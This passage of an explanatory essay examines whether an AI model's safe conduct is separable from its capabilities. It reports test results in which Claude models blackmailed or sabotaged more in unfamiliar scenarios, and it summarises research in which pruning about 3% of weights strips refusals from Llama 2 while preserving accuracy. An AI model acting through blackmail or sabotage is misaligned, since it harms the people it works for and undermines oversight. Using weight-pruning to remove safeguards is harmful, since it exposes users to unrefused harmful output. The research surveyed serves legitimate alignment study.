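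Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, had shown the same weakness. It had trained on imitation dilemmas and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. In one sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Its good conduct seems to have been tied partly to the Claude character, as the persona account would predict.

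Successes of this kind may be the exception. Lindsey (2026), writing for an Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, judges in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". He reports that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues selected their best methods from many attempts and Lindsey describes how such attempts usually turn out. But Lindsey was writing seven months later, so the methods Kutasov and colleagues reported in May had evidently not solved the problem. One of his team's aims is to predict how training will shape a model's alignment, which developers cannot yet do reliably.

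For the inseparability claim, poor generalisation matters as much as lost capability. If training changes a model's conduct only in situations like the training examples, the model loses little capability partly because so little has changed. The relevant results in *Teaching Claude Why* are rates of misconduct and audit scores. They show that conduct did change, and fairly broadly with the advice examples. They don't show whether the models lost capability, which would take scores in mathematics, programming and other skills for the same models before and after training. Three million tokens is a small amount of training, so a large loss seems unlikely, but it can't be ruled out, because a few thousand examples of insecure code were enough to change a model broadly.

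### Whether safety has its own place in the network

If a network stored its safe conduct in one set of weights and its skills in another, developers could adjust either without touching the other. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for such a division in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They estimated how much each weight in Llama 2 chat models mattered for refusing harmful requests, and separately how much it mattered for ordinary helpful answers. One of their measures is

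importance = | weight × gradient of the loss |

which approximates how much the model's error on a set of examples would change if the weight became zero. They then took the weights that ranked high for safety, discarded any that also ranked high for usefulness, and set the rest to zero. About 3% of the weights were enough. The models lost much of their safety and kept most of their accuracy on standard tests.

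This shows that a model can lose good conduct without losing much measured skill. It is weaker evidence that safety and usefulness depend on separate weights than it first appears, because the method excludes the weights that serve both. Suppose 5% of a model's weights matter most for safety, and three fifths of those also matter for usefulness. The method would remove only the 2% that aren't shared, so safety and usefulness would look separate even though most of the safety weights serve both. The accuracy tests were also mostly short questions with a few possible answers, which would miss damage to long reasoning or to tact. Further training could still make the models harmful when the researchers froze the safety weights, so changing those weights was not the only way to cause bad conduct.

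*Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) instead reports overlap between safety and a model's other behaviour. The researchers studied directions of change in the weights rather than single weights. They compared models before and after alignment training, identified the directions of greatest change, and tested what happened when they kept or removed the part of a later update that lay along those directions. They also compared the internal activity that harmful and harmless prompts produce. They found no set of directions that controlled safety alone, because the directions that strongly affected safety also strongly affected the model's other behaviour.

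The two findings can both be true. A small group of weights may be necessary for refusals and nearly irrelevant to answering exam questions, while the broad changes made by training affect behavior and capability together. It would then be easy to remove safety without affecting capability, but not to improve it without doing so. Both studies also define safety narrowly, mainly as refusing harmful requests, and honesty may depend on knowledge in a way that refusal doesn't.

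There is a mathematical reason to expect some overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a feature i, such as toxicity, as its largest overlap with any other feature:

Eᵢ = max over j ≠ i of | vᵢ · vⱼ |

Each v is a direction of length 1 in the model's internal activity. If E is 0, a developer can push the activity along one direction without affecting any other feature. If E is 0.8, every push also moves some other feature by 0.8 as much. When a network represents N features in M dimensions and N is larger than M, the largest overlap cannot be less than

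√( (N − M) / ((N − 1) · M) )

The formula gives 0.43 for the toy network's 12 features and four dimensions. Some features must therefore interfere with one another, but it doesn't follow that toxicity must interfere with a useful skill.

The amount of interference depends on the data. When Li and colleagues gave the toy network more examples of a rare feature, that feature's entanglement fell sharply, towards the average for the others. They use this to explain why training on 4chan text made toxicity easier to steer. The evidence from their language models is more modest, since simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity detected toxicity only about one percentage point more accurately when the models had been trained with 4chan text.

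Developers may also be able to create a separation that ordinary training doesn't produce. Anthropic's *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* describes a method that confines knowledge with both harmless and dangerous uses to particular modules of a network, which a developer can switch on or off. Like the biology filter, this method controls what a model knows. Values may be harder to confine, because honesty matters in answers on any subject, while virology comes up in a limited set of documents.
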